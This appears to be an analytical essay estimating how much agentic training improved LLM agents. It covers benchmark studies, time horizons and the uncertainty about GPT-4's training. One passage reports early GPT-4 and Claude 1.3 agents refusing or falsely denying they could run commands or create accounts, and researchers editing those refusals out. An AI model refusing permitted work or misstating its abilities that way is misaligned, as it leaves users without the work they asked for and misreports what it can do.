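Researchers can still test open-weight models from the period, and mini-SWE-agent is a suitable scaffold. It is a basic ReAct loop with only a command line, and the SWE-bench website uses it to compare models on Verified. In July 2025 it reached 65% with about 100 lines of Python, according to the SWE-bench news page. GPT-4 had solved 22.4% of the same set with SWE-agent's specialized tools. By 2025 the best models no longer needed an interface like SWE-agent's to do well, although Epoch AI still considers the scaffold as important to a Verified score as the model's ability.

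Part of that rise may come from models having seen the problems in training. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described the test as increasingly contaminated and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. Contamination is less of a concern for older models, whose training ended before most discussion of these problems appeared online. Yang and colleagues found that SWE-agent's success did not depend on an issue's age.

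The open-weight models of the period are imperfect substitutes for GPT-4. Yang and colleagues tried Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder in SWE-agent and found that they performed poorly. Llama 3 could read only about 8,000 tokens at a time, too few for a long run. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct is a better candidate because it could complete whole runs in Moatless Tools. Testing it in a newer scaffold would show how much more it could do than people saw at the time. GPT-4's scores from before the shutdown are only a lower bound on what it could do.

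## How much did agentic training add once it came?

In the best-controlled experiment so far, agentic training raised an open-weight chat model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 11% to 39% with the same kind of scaffold. SWE-agent's redesigned commands had raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on SWE-bench Lite by 7 points over a plain command line. Gains in other training studies ranged from a few points to 80, and the largest was on a kind of task the model had practised. Some of those gains came from fixing badly formatted replies or copying a stronger model.

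### One model, before and after

The most useful studies train a model on multi-step runs and then put it back into the scaffold it used before. *FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023) trained several models on GPT-4's runs at answering questions with a search engine. *AgentTuning* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4's runs on six kinds of task. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) focused on software repair. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) did too, but the model learned from its own attempts.

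| Study | Model | Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 2 chat, 7 billion parameters | 500 runs by GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 14.8% | 26.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 500 runs by GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 31.4% | 39.2% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Llama 2 chat, 70 billion | 1,866 runs, mostly by GPT-4, plus ordinary conversations | ALFWorld (trained on) | 6.0% | 86.0% |
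| Zeng and colleagues | Same | Same | WebArena (not trained on) | 0.6% | 3.8% |
| Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | 491 runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 7.0% | 20.6% |
| Golubev and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 6,548 of its own successful runs, then reinforcement learning | SWE-bench Verified | 11.4% | 39.0% |

All six models that Chen and colleagues trained improved, by 6 to 13 points. The trained GPT-3.5 came close to the 42.0% that GPT-4 scored with ReAct prompting, even without worked examples in its prompt. Training also reduced the effect of tool failures. When the search tool returned nothing half the time, the prompted GPT-3.5 fell from 31.4% to 20.8%, while the trained one fell from 39.2% to 33.6%. GPT-3.5 reached about 35% after training on only 100 runs, but the Llama models could not learn even the format from 200.

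*Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent* (2024) reports less encouraging results from the same method, using runs from GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4. With prompting alone, GPT-3.5 scored 32.0% on HotpotQA. It scored 27.8% after training on 162 runs and only 33.8% after training on 512. Llama 2 70B did worse than with prompting in both cases. On a set of yes-or-no questions, however, training on 283 runs raised both models' scores by more than 5 points. Some of the benefit in *FireAct* therefore probably came from imitating GPT-4, a better agent than any of the models being trained.

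### Did the training carry over to new tasks?

If the hidden-skill view is right, agentic training should also improve performance on new kinds of task. Zeng and colleagues tested this on six held-out tasks, combining the results into a score where an average model gets 1. With training, the largest Llama 2 model's score rose from 0.51 to 1.40, close to GPT-3.5's 1.49.

But four fifths of the training mix consisted of ordinary conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the researchers also trained models on these conversations alone:

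| Llama 2 chat, score on held-out tasks | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Trained on conversations only | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Trained on agent runs only | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Trained on both | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.40 |

Training on agent runs gave the two smaller models essentially no improvement beyond what they gained from training on conversations. For the largest model, the conversations alone produced slightly more than half of the gain. This is some of the best evidence that better chat training can make a better agent without any practice at multi-step action.

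More than a third of the largest model's gain also came from a single test, MiniWoB++, a set of small tasks on simple web pages. The original 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.7% on it, while the 13-billion one scored 19.6%. A larger model is unlikely to be less capable of such simple tasks, so the low score probably reflects trouble with the format. Zeng and colleagues found that training greatly reduced invalid actions, repetition and refusals. They concluded that Llama 2 already had agent abilities, which training had activated. That explanation fits the largest model well, but the smaller ones had the same training and showed almost no transfer from the agent runs.

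### Training on software repair

Pan and colleagues built SWE-Gym, a set of 2,438 repair tasks from projects that SWE-bench does not use. They ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on these tasks in OpenHands, a general scaffold that follows the ReAct pattern, and trained Qwen2.5-Coder models on the 491 runs that succeeded. The models improved at all three sizes. They also looped less, though looping remained common. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of runs in which the 32-billion-parameter model took the same action three times in a row fell from 29.4% to 23.8%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it fell from 39.6% to 21.0%.

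The same paper also reports results from two scaffolds. In OpenHands, training raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Lite from 3.0% to 15.3%. In Moatless Tools, which leads the model through human-designed stages, the model scored 19.0% without training, so the fixed stages helped it more than the training did. Training it on its own successes in Moatless Tools raised its score only to 19.7%. Much of what the model learned from the 491 runs may have been how to organize its work, which Moatless Tools already did for it.

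Golubev and colleagues used no stronger model at all. Their scaffold followed SWE-agent's design, and the training had three stages:

1. They ran Qwen2.5 ten times on each of about 7,200 repair tasks and trained it on the successful runs, skipping any step that had caused a formatting error. Its score on Verified rose from 11.4% to 20.5%.
2. In reinforcement learning, the model made ten new attempts at each problem. An attempt earned 1 if its patch passed the tests and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for taking too many steps. The score rose to 35.7%.
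3. A second round used harder problems and allowed twice as much text and twice as many steps. The score rose to 39.0%.

Reinforcement learning compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If $R_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $\bar{R}$ the average of the ten and $\sigma_R$ their standard deviation, then the attempt's advantage is roughly

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

If two of the ten attempts succeed and none is too long, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each success gets an advantage of 2 and each failure gets −0.5. Training makes the steps in the successful runs more likely and those in the failed runs less likely. If all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This method can therefore start only from problems that the model already solves occasionally.

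The result also held on newer tasks from June 2025, which Golubev and colleagues had kept out of the training data. The model's score on these rose from 14.6% to 31.7%. The gain was large partly because the untrained model started from a low score, mainly because it formatted commands badly. After the first stage had fixed much of that problem, reinforcement learning added another 18.5 points, though the last few were partly due to longer runs.

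Newer models have also gained from agentic training. *SWE-Universe* (2026) reports that agentic reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers programming languages other than Python, from about 32% to a peak of 42.0%.

### LIMI and the case for very few examples

In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained the open-weight model GLM-4.5 on 78 examples, and its score on AgencyBench, a set of ten multi-part projects, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. Each example was a record of GPT-5 working with one of four doctoral students on a software or research task until they completed it. The records averaged about 42,000 tokens. Training the same model on 10,000 examples from another collection raised its score to only 47.8%, and training on either of two other collections lowered it below 45.1%.

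Seventy-eight examples seem too few to teach a model to program or do research, so the result suggests that GLM-4.5 already had those skills. But GLM-4.5 was more than a plain chat model. Xiao and colleagues describe it as a model for reasoning, coding and agentic tasks, with a 90.6% success rate at calling tools. Its skills may therefore have come from earlier agentic training. *LIMI* shows that developers can redirect a trained agent with few examples, but it provides little evidence about what untapped skills GPT-4 had.

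The gain was also much smaller on the seven other scores that the paper reports with the same tools, where the average rose only from 42.1% to 45.6%. AgencyBench resembles the training data more closely, as both cover collaborative software development and research. The paper illustrates its user requests with a five-part project to build the board game Gomoku, and one of AgencyBench's ten tasks is to build a Gomoku game. With so few tasks, such similarities can affect the overall score.

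### New ability or greater reliability?

A higher score can mean that a model solves problems it never could before, or that it more often solves problems it sometimes could. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and visual problems. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one maths test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

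Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 hard school maths questions that it had rarely answered correctly, and found at least one valid solution to 24 of them. They concluded that reinforcement learning made existing solutions more likely but did not add new ones, and could narrow the range of problems a model could solve. Training on a stronger model's answers did widen that range. Later researchers disputed the general conclusion. Some found that longer reinforcement learning did expand what a model could solve, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the same for training with a curriculum.

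These experiments used problems that a model answers in one reply. Yue and colleagues suggested that interaction over many turns might give a different result, and two groups have since tested this.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter chat model a search tool and trained it on 200 HotpotQA questions. One version learned by imitating expert runs, and another by reinforcement learning. The table shows how many of 100 problems each version solved at least once in 64 attempts.

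| Problems | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Questions with two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Questions where the second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the last kind of question, the model trained by reinforcement learning did slightly worse than the untrained one with a single attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but pulled ahead after about four attempts. Yue and colleagues found the reverse pattern. Zhai and colleagues conclude that agentic training adds ability, but their evidence is thin. The trained model solved five questions that the untrained one did not and failed one that the untrained one solved. If training had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. A model may also be able to solve a question that it failed on every attempt, since a model with a 1% chance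 of success per attempt has a 53% chance of failing 64 times in a row. The difference between reinforcement learning and imitation, nine questions against one, is more convincing.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a clearer advantage on four tests of multi-step action. They also varied the number of turns. The table shows the share of problems that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in eight attempts.

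| Test | A quarter of the turns: untrained | A quarter of the turns: trained | All turns: untrained | All turns: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (crossing a grid with holes) | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| DeepCoder-MT (programming) | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| BFCL (calling tools) | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| InterCode-SQL (databases) | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

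Training helped only when the agent had time to use what it had learned. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put the trained and untrained versions of the model in identical situations and compared their next actions. The trained version chose the better action in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of the grid situations. When the researchers first inserted a mistake, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. Starting from a mistake, the trained version solved 38.5% of the programming problems, compared with 22.9% for the untrained version.

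This is direct evidence that agentic training teaches recovery, the skill GPT-4 most obviously lacked when it repeated failed commands. It also suggests how both sides of the dispute could be right. Zhu and colleagues found that the untrained model assigned fairly high probability to most of the trained model's individual actions, but low probability to the whole sequence, because the probabilities multiply. An agent that takes an acceptable step 98% of the time needs about eight attempts on average to get through 100 steps once, while one that does so 90% of the time needs about 38,000. In principle the second agent already has the ability, but a user would almost never see it succeed.

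Golubev and colleagues' results are consistent with this view. The share of Verified problems that Qwen2.5 solved at least once in ten attempts rose from 31.0% to 58.4% after training, so the trained model solved some problems that the untrained model had failed in all ten attempts. If the power law that Brown and colleagues fitted to repeated attempts holds here, the untrained model would need about 23 attempts and a perfect checker to match the trained model's single attempt, and about 180 to match its ten. This extrapolation from two points is rough, and it doesn't show whether the two curves would eventually cross. Still, replacing 23 attempts and a perfect checker with one attempt is very useful to an agent working alone, whether or not this counts as a new ability.

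### Other causes of progress

Developers improved their models in several other ways during the same period. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, had much more pretraining than GPT-4o and no reasoning training, so it is a rough test of what scale alone could do. OpenAI reported that it solved 38.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 30.7% for GPT-4o and 61.0% for o3-mini, a smaller model with reasoning training. More pretraining therefore helped, but less than the newer methods did. The comparison is imperfect because these were OpenAI's best internal results, perhaps with different scaffolds, and outsiders do not know what kinds of examples went into GPT-4.5's later training.

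Reasoning training is the most important rival explanation. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called reinforcement learning from automatically checked answers the "de facto new major stage" of training in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said that models that practise on maths and code puzzles learn to break problems into steps and to go back and forth until they work things out. These skills should also help an agent, even if its model has never acted in an environment.

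o1 shows that the two kinds of training are nevertheless different. It reasoned much better than GPT-4o, but METR changed its scaffold because it seemed to struggle to act as an agent. Zhai and colleagues found the separation from the other side, since reinforcement learning with a search tool left their model's maths score exactly where it was.

The boundary between agentic and other training is less sharp in software. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a model trained with reinforcement learning in the fixed steps of Agentless, where it never chose what to do next. The model also improved in scaffolds that let it choose. Writing a correct patch is part of an agent's job, so a model that gets better at it will do better as an agent even if it has learned nothing new about managing a long task.

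Comparing models on the same scaffold removes one of these causes. In mini-SWE-agent's basic loop, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o solved about 22% of SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5 solved 65%. Nearly all of that difference must come from the models, but it combines the effects of pretraining, reasoning training, agentic training and possibly exposure to the test problems.

Golubev and colleagues' comparison of open-weight models is more informative, because one of the models had a known amount of extra training. All of them ran in the same scaffold:

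| Model | SWE-bench Verified, one attempt | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 11.4% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion, reasoning switched off | 20.4% | 44.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 22.8% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion, after agentic training | 39.0% | 58.4% |

Qwen3 solved nearly twice as many problems as Qwen2.5 with fewer than half the parameters, but Qwen2.5 with dedicated training solved nearly twice as many as Qwen3. gpt-oss-120b solved far fewer problems than the trained Qwen2.5 with one attempt, but exactly as many with ten. In this scaffold, at least, those two models differed more in reliability than in the range of problems they could solve.

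### How much of the rise in time horizons?

GPT-4's 50% time horizon was about 4 minutes. METR puts GPT-5's, from August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, which is 34 times as long. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and noted that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That suggests a horizon near or above 16 hours, or at least 240 times GPT-4's if we take the figure at face value. Developers have released stronger models since, so horizons were probably longer still by late 2026.

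The controlled studies offer one way to estimate how much agentic training contributed. Using the same conversion as for scaffolds, the increase in the odds of success corresponds to a time horizon about 4 times as long in Pan and colleagues' experiment and about 6 times as long in Golubev and colleagues'. A sixfold increase would have given GPT-4 a horizon of roughly 25 minutes, slightly longer than the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 20 minutes but much shorter than GPT-5's.

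The long-term trend offers another comparison. According to Kwa and colleagues, GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds in 2019, and their original figure for GPT-4 was 5 minutes. Horizons grew about 150-fold in four years, doubling roughly every seven months, before developers were known to train general models as agents. At that pace, the best model of spring 2026 would have had a horizon of about 3 hours. The actual horizon is about 5 times that, and the difference would reflect reasoning training as well as agentic training.

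This second estimate depends on whether the old sources of growth would have kept going, and there is reason to doubt that. GPT-4o, released 14 months after GPT-4, had a horizon of only 6 minutes, and GPT-4.5 improved less on GPT-4o than the reasoning models did. If pretraining and chat training had largely run out of easy gains, the newer kinds of training account for most of the rise since 2024, which is far more than fivefold.

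Neither calculation can show how much agentic training added, because the causes also depend on each other. In *AgentTuning*, training on agent runs improved performance on new tasks only in the largest model, so better pretraining can make agentic training more effective. Reinforcement learning can reward long reasoning and tool use in the same run, so their effects can't be clearly separated. Large developers also train on far more tasks than the academic groups could afford, and they rarely publish before-and-after results. METR chooses among several scaffolds for each new model, so its series doesn't compare models on a fixed scaffold either.

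A reasonable estimate is that a modest amount of agentic training can make a 2024 chat model's time horizon four to six times as long. The largest developers have probably gained more than that since. The evidence is strongest that agentic training helps models recover from errors and stay on course during long runs, and weakest that it supplied the knowledge and programming skill these runs also require.

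## How sure can we be that these models had no agentic training?

These estimates assume that the starting models had no agentic training, and for commercial models only the developers know whether that is true. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the training only briefly. GPT-4 learned to predict text from public and licensed sources, and then had reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI gave no further details of how it built the dataset or trained the model, citing competition and safety. The first GPT-4 very probably had no agentic training on anything like today's scale, but we can't rule out a small amount.

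### OpenAI had already trained a browsing agent

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web, 15 months before OpenAI released GPT-4. The system worked like this:

1. The scaffold gave the model the question, the text of the current page and a summary of its progress. The model replied with one command, such as to search, click a link, scroll or quote a passage.
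2. People used the same browser to answer questions. The model learned to imitate their commands from about 6,000 of these demonstrations.
3. People compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and a second model learned to predict which answer they would prefer.
4. The researchers tried reinforcement learning against this second model, but got their best results by having the browsing model produce 64 answers and submitting the one with the highest predicted preference.

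WebGPT had both kinds of agentic training, imitation of trajectories and reinforcement learning in an environment, well before AutoGPT existed. People preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

Nakano and colleagues thought that a model trained only on natural text could not use their browser, because it would not know the valid commands. ReAct solved this problem the following year by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. The need for specially formatted commands is therefore a weak reason to think that GPT-4 must have had agentic training.

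OpenAI did have the data and expertise for agentic training, though. Its *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) names WebGPT as a motivation for ChatGPT's browsing tool and lists three of the WebGPT researchers as contributors. No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on WebGPT's browsing demonstrations. If it did, the demonstrations could have helped with similar tasks, since GPT-3.5 improved at answering questions with a search engine after training on only 100 runs. They would probably have helped less with repairing software or operating a desktop.

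### The record for each model

| Model | What is public about its training | What is unknown | Value as an untrained baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Text prediction and human feedback | Whether the feedback covered tools or multi-step work | Good, but not certain |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Also trained to recognize when to call a function and to write the call | Whether the examples went beyond one call | Borderline |
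| Claude 1.3, 2023 | Chat training, including training to refuse unethical requests | Any training with tools | Fairly good |
| Llama 2 chat, 2023 | Open weights and chat training | The full contents of the training data | Fairly good |
| Claude 2, 2023, and Claude 3, 2024 | Anthropic worked on tool use at some point before October 2024 | Whether these models had any of that training | Uncertain, especially for Claude 3 |
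| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Imitation of example answers and human feedback | How many of the examples involved tools | Doubtful |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | The same earlier tool-use work may apply | Whether it included multi-step tasks | Doubtful |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Trained to carry out tasks on a computer screen | The amount of this training, and any other agentic training | Unsuitable |

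Some versions of GPT-4 supported ChatGPT plugins. Kinniment and colleagues used the March version without plugin support for two of their agents, and noted that a plugin version might make a more capable agent. OpenAI said that it put each plugin's documentation in the prompt, but did not say in the announcement whether it had also trained the model to use plugins. GPT-4's 15% on GAIA came from ChatGPT with plugins, so that score is weaker evidence about a model without agentic training than a score from the March version would be.

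The name "gpt-4" can be misleading too. On 27 June 2023, OpenAI switched the model behind this name from the March version to the June version, which had function-calling training. Programmers could still request the March version by its full name, but a later experiment that used only the general name probably tested the June version. This may not have changed the results much, because Voyager performed about as well with either version.

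GPT-4o's training is also poorly documented. In a document about GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) described it as supervised fine-tuning and human feedback. Those terms don't specify the tasks, since supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to write a poem or to imitate a hundred-step software repair. GPT-4o came out 11 months after OpenAI introduced function-calling training, so it would be surprising if it had no such training.

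The updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the clearest case of agentic training. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, the company trained it on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access. The model quickly generalized to other software and retried tasks when it met obstacles. It scored 14.9% on OSWorld from screenshots alone, compared with 7.7% for the next-best model. Its 20-minute time horizon therefore doesn't belong in a baseline for models without agentic training, although training on screens may have contributed little to its gains on METR's command-line tasks.

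### What the early models' behaviour suggests

The early agents sometimes wrote that they could not take actions. In the phone-call task, GPT-4 found a suitable service and then wrote that, as a language model, it could not create an account or use the service. Claude 1.3 sometimes wrote that it could not run commands on the server, although the scaffold was set up to run them. Kinniment and colleagues edited out such refusals, for example by replacing "I cannot complete this task" with a promise to make a plan.

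A model with extensive practice at running commands would probably not deny having this ability, so these denials are evidence against large amounts of agentic training. They don't rule out a small number of browsing examples. GPT-4's tendency to repeat failed commands is also evidence against extensive agentic training.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes ARC Evals' tests as having "no task-specific finetuning", a widely quoted phrase. This means that nobody fine-tuned the model for those tasks, but OpenAI's general training could still have included other multi-step tasks.

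There is also some evidence that GPT-4 did have agentic training. OpenAI found that human-feedback training made no difference to GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exam questions, but in METR's agent tests, the June 2023 chat model completed six times as many tasks as the base model. Undisclosed practice with tools could explain why OpenAI's later training helped with agent tasks but not exams. So could ordinary instruction training, because an exam answer is only one letter, while an agent has to follow a format for many steps. The gap could also reflect the little time METR spent on the base model's prompts, or the June model's function-calling training.

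### Less visible routes

A developer can give a model some relevant practice without setting out to train an agent. Suppose a user pastes in broken code, runs the model's suggested fix, and pastes in the next error, doing the scaffold's job by hand. If human raters score the model's later replies, the model learns something about responding to the results of its own suggestions. But each score applies to one reply, so the model may still learn little about managing a long task. OpenAI did not disclose how many conversations like this it used to train GPT-4.

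Test questions can enter the training text as well. OpenAI found that it had accidentally included parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests, in GPT-4's training data, so it left BIG-bench out of its results. It deliberately included part of the training set for GSM8K, a school maths test on which GPT-4 scored 92%. Such material differs from agentic training because it can supply answers without giving the model any practice at acting. It still makes an untrained agent look more capable than it is, for instance if the agent reproduces a published bug fix instead of working it out.

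After 2023, records of agents at work became another possible source of agentic training. Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* lists six open collections of coding runs, about 428,000 in total, produced by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and newer models. *Agent Data Protocol* (2025) lists other kinds of records, including about 1,000 human demonstrations on real websites and over a million synthetic examples of tool use. If such records end up in the text a developer collects from the web for training, a new model learns to imitate agents even if the developer didn't intend it.

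AutoGPT could not have affected the training of the first GPT-4, which OpenAI released two weeks before AutoGPT appeared. Users' AutoGPT runs were unlikely to feed directly into OpenAI's later models, because the company promised in March 2023 not to train on data that customers sent through its API. That promise did not cover transcripts that people published online.

Accidental exposure to agent data was probably slight. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, say that pretraining datasets usually contain almost no agent interactions, and give the one for NVIDIA's Nemotron models as an example. Developers can find related material on the web if they look for it. *Hephaestus* (2025) describes searching web text for documents that resemble software documentation and records of actions, and *MidTool* (2026) describes collecting similar material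 from web pages, PDFs and code repositories. Deliberately selecting such material could affect a model much more than a few stray transcripts would.

### Why newer base models are a poor comparison

Developers now often add agent data before chat training begins, either during pretraining or in a separate stage called midtraining. A new base model, which nobody has trained for conversation, can therefore still have been trained on billions of tokens of agents doing tasks. For this reason, testing one in an old scaffold may not avoid the uncertainty that exists about GPT-4.

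The amounts are far larger than WebGPT's 6,000 demonstrations. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) describes 150 billion tokens of agent trajectories and exercises in the skills they require, covering maths, programming and research. The maths data alone includes about 1.4 million trajectories. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes about 300 billion tokens of trajectories that stronger models, including Claude, produced in settings such as file systems and simulated shops. A good WebShop score from a model with that training would be weak evidence of what text prediction alone can do.

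Other developers have used similar methods. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) describes further pre-training of an existing Qwen3 base model on about 200 billion tokens of agent and reasoning data. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes over a million tasks for generating more trajectories and a test of how well the model predicts unseen trajectories.

Singhal and colleagues measured the effect of including agent runs in midtraining. They trained a Nemotron model on 100 billion tokens, mostly code, repair histories and other material from software projects. Agent runs made up 10% to 15% of the tokens. They gave a second version the same kind of midtraining without agent runs, and gave a third no midtraining. All three then had identical fine-tuning for agent work.

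| Midtraining | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 55.9% | 22.9% |
| Without agent runs | 60.5% | 57.1% | 18.5% |
| With agent runs | 63.5% | 59.6% | 25.1% |

The agent runs account for most of the improvement, though the researchers consider the Terminal-Bench results noisy. These differences may greatly understate what the runs would do for a model with no other agentic training, because all three versions then trained on another 100 billion tokens of agent-focused fine-tuning data. The experiment shows that agent data in midtraining still matters after that much fine-tuning, but not how well the three models would have performed if the researchers had only prompted them after midtraining.

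### Models with known training data

Fully open models provide clearer evidence than models with only open weights, because their developers also publish the training data. Anyone can run Llama 2, but outsiders can't search everything it was trained on. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) introduced a fully open family, OLMo 2. Its chat version, OLMo 2 Instruct, does not support function calling, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). The developers did train Olmo 3 Instruct for function calling, and they published the examples.

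OLMo 2 Instruct is a good candidate for an untrained baseline if a search of its training data finds no agent trajectories. Its developers tested the base model on standard language benchmarks. Running the chat version through ALFWorld with ReAct prompts would take little compute and be more informative for this question than those benchmarks.

Such models are weak, which limits what we can learn from their failures. When Dettmers (2026) began working on coding agents, he found that an open model with 8 billion parameters scored "basically 0%" on SWE-bench. The model may have failed because it lacked practice at acting or because it was too small to write the patches. We could learn much more from a success. If a model with thoroughly checked training data completed even some of the household games, agentic training would clearly be unnecessary for those games.

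A less usual way to get clean data is to use old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931 and a matching model on modern web text. Some later text got into the first model's training data, as its slight knowledge of the Second World War shows, but that data should contain almost nothing about computers.

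The researchers also gave a series of such models examples of Python programs and asked for new ones. All the correct answers were single lines or small changes to an example. One model turned a program for encoding a simple cipher into a decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests that a text predictor can pick up a little of an unfamiliar format from its prompt, but debugging a program over many steps requires much more than that. The chat version of the older model is less useful here because Levine and colleagues trained it partly on conversations with Claude.

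ricdomolm, in *talkie-web-coder*, reports what happened after both base models had the same training on software-repair trajectories. The training set contained 100,000 runs. On 446 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the older-text model then solved 4.48% and its web-trained twin solved 5.75%, a difference of about six problems. Reading the modern web thus gave the twin only a small advantage once both had practised the task. But both scores are so low that they may hide a larger difference in ability, and a bigger model could make much better use of what it had read. The comparison also lacks scores from before the repair training, so it can't show how much either model gained.

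### What successes and failures can prove

If an untrained model completes a task, agentic training was unnecessary for that task. If it fails, agentic training may still be unnecessary, since a different prompt, a better tool or another attempt might have worked. Let $P(m,s,k,d)$ be the success rate of model $m$ with scaffold $s$ and $k$ attempts in domain $d$. An experiment with a particular scaffold $s_0$ and number of attempts $k_0$ gives only a lower bound on what the model can do:

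$$\max_{s,k} P(m,s,k,d) \geq P(m,s_0,k_0,d)$$

GPT-4's four-minute horizon is therefore a lower bound for that model on METR's kind of software task. It is not a limit on larger models without agentic training, and it does not apply to desktop work. Results also depend on the number of attempts. DeepSeek's score rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, although that result required a perfect checker.

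Undisclosed agentic training would cause an error in the other direction. If GPT-4 had been trained on agentic tasks, its score might be higher than a model of the same size could reach without such training, and we could no longer treat the score as a lower bound for such models. For the March 2023 version, poor elicitation was probably the larger error, because the benefits of better scaffolds are well documented, while the main reason to suspect hidden agentic training is that OpenAI had the opportunity. For the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, disclosed agentic training is the more obvious problem.

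This uncertainty also limits what we can infer from a product that beats the baseline. Genie, a coding assistant from the London startup Cosine, raised the best score on the full SWE-bench by more than 30%, according to *Agentic Coding Strides Forward*. Suppose Cosine had kept its training secret. An outsider might have inferred agentic training from the score, but there would have been several innocent explanations:

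- **A better scaffold.** Genie repeatedly retrieved information, planned, wrote code and ran it. On SWE-bench Lite, changing the scaffold from SWE-agent to Agentless raised the number of problems solved by an unmodified GPT-4o by 75%.
- **A newer model.** Genie used GPT-4o, while some competing results came from older models.
- **A longer context window.** Genie's was larger than the standard one, though Cosine did not disclose its size.
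- **More attempts.** An agent can generate many patches and submit only the one that passes the most tests.
- **Ordinary programming training.** Practice at writing a patch in one reply can improve the code without teaching the model to act over many steps.
- **Familiar problems.** The model may have seen some of the fixes in its training text.

Cosine fine-tuned GPT-4o for Genie, but we couldn't have known this from the score alone. We also can't tell from the score how much of Genie's lead came from the extra training.

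A high benchmark score doesn't by itself show that a model had agentic training. Devin's SWE-bench score was about seven times Claude 2's original one, but SWE-agent later nearly matched it with an unmodified GPT-4 Turbo. To find out how much training contributed, outsiders would need results for the same model in the same scaffold before and after that training.
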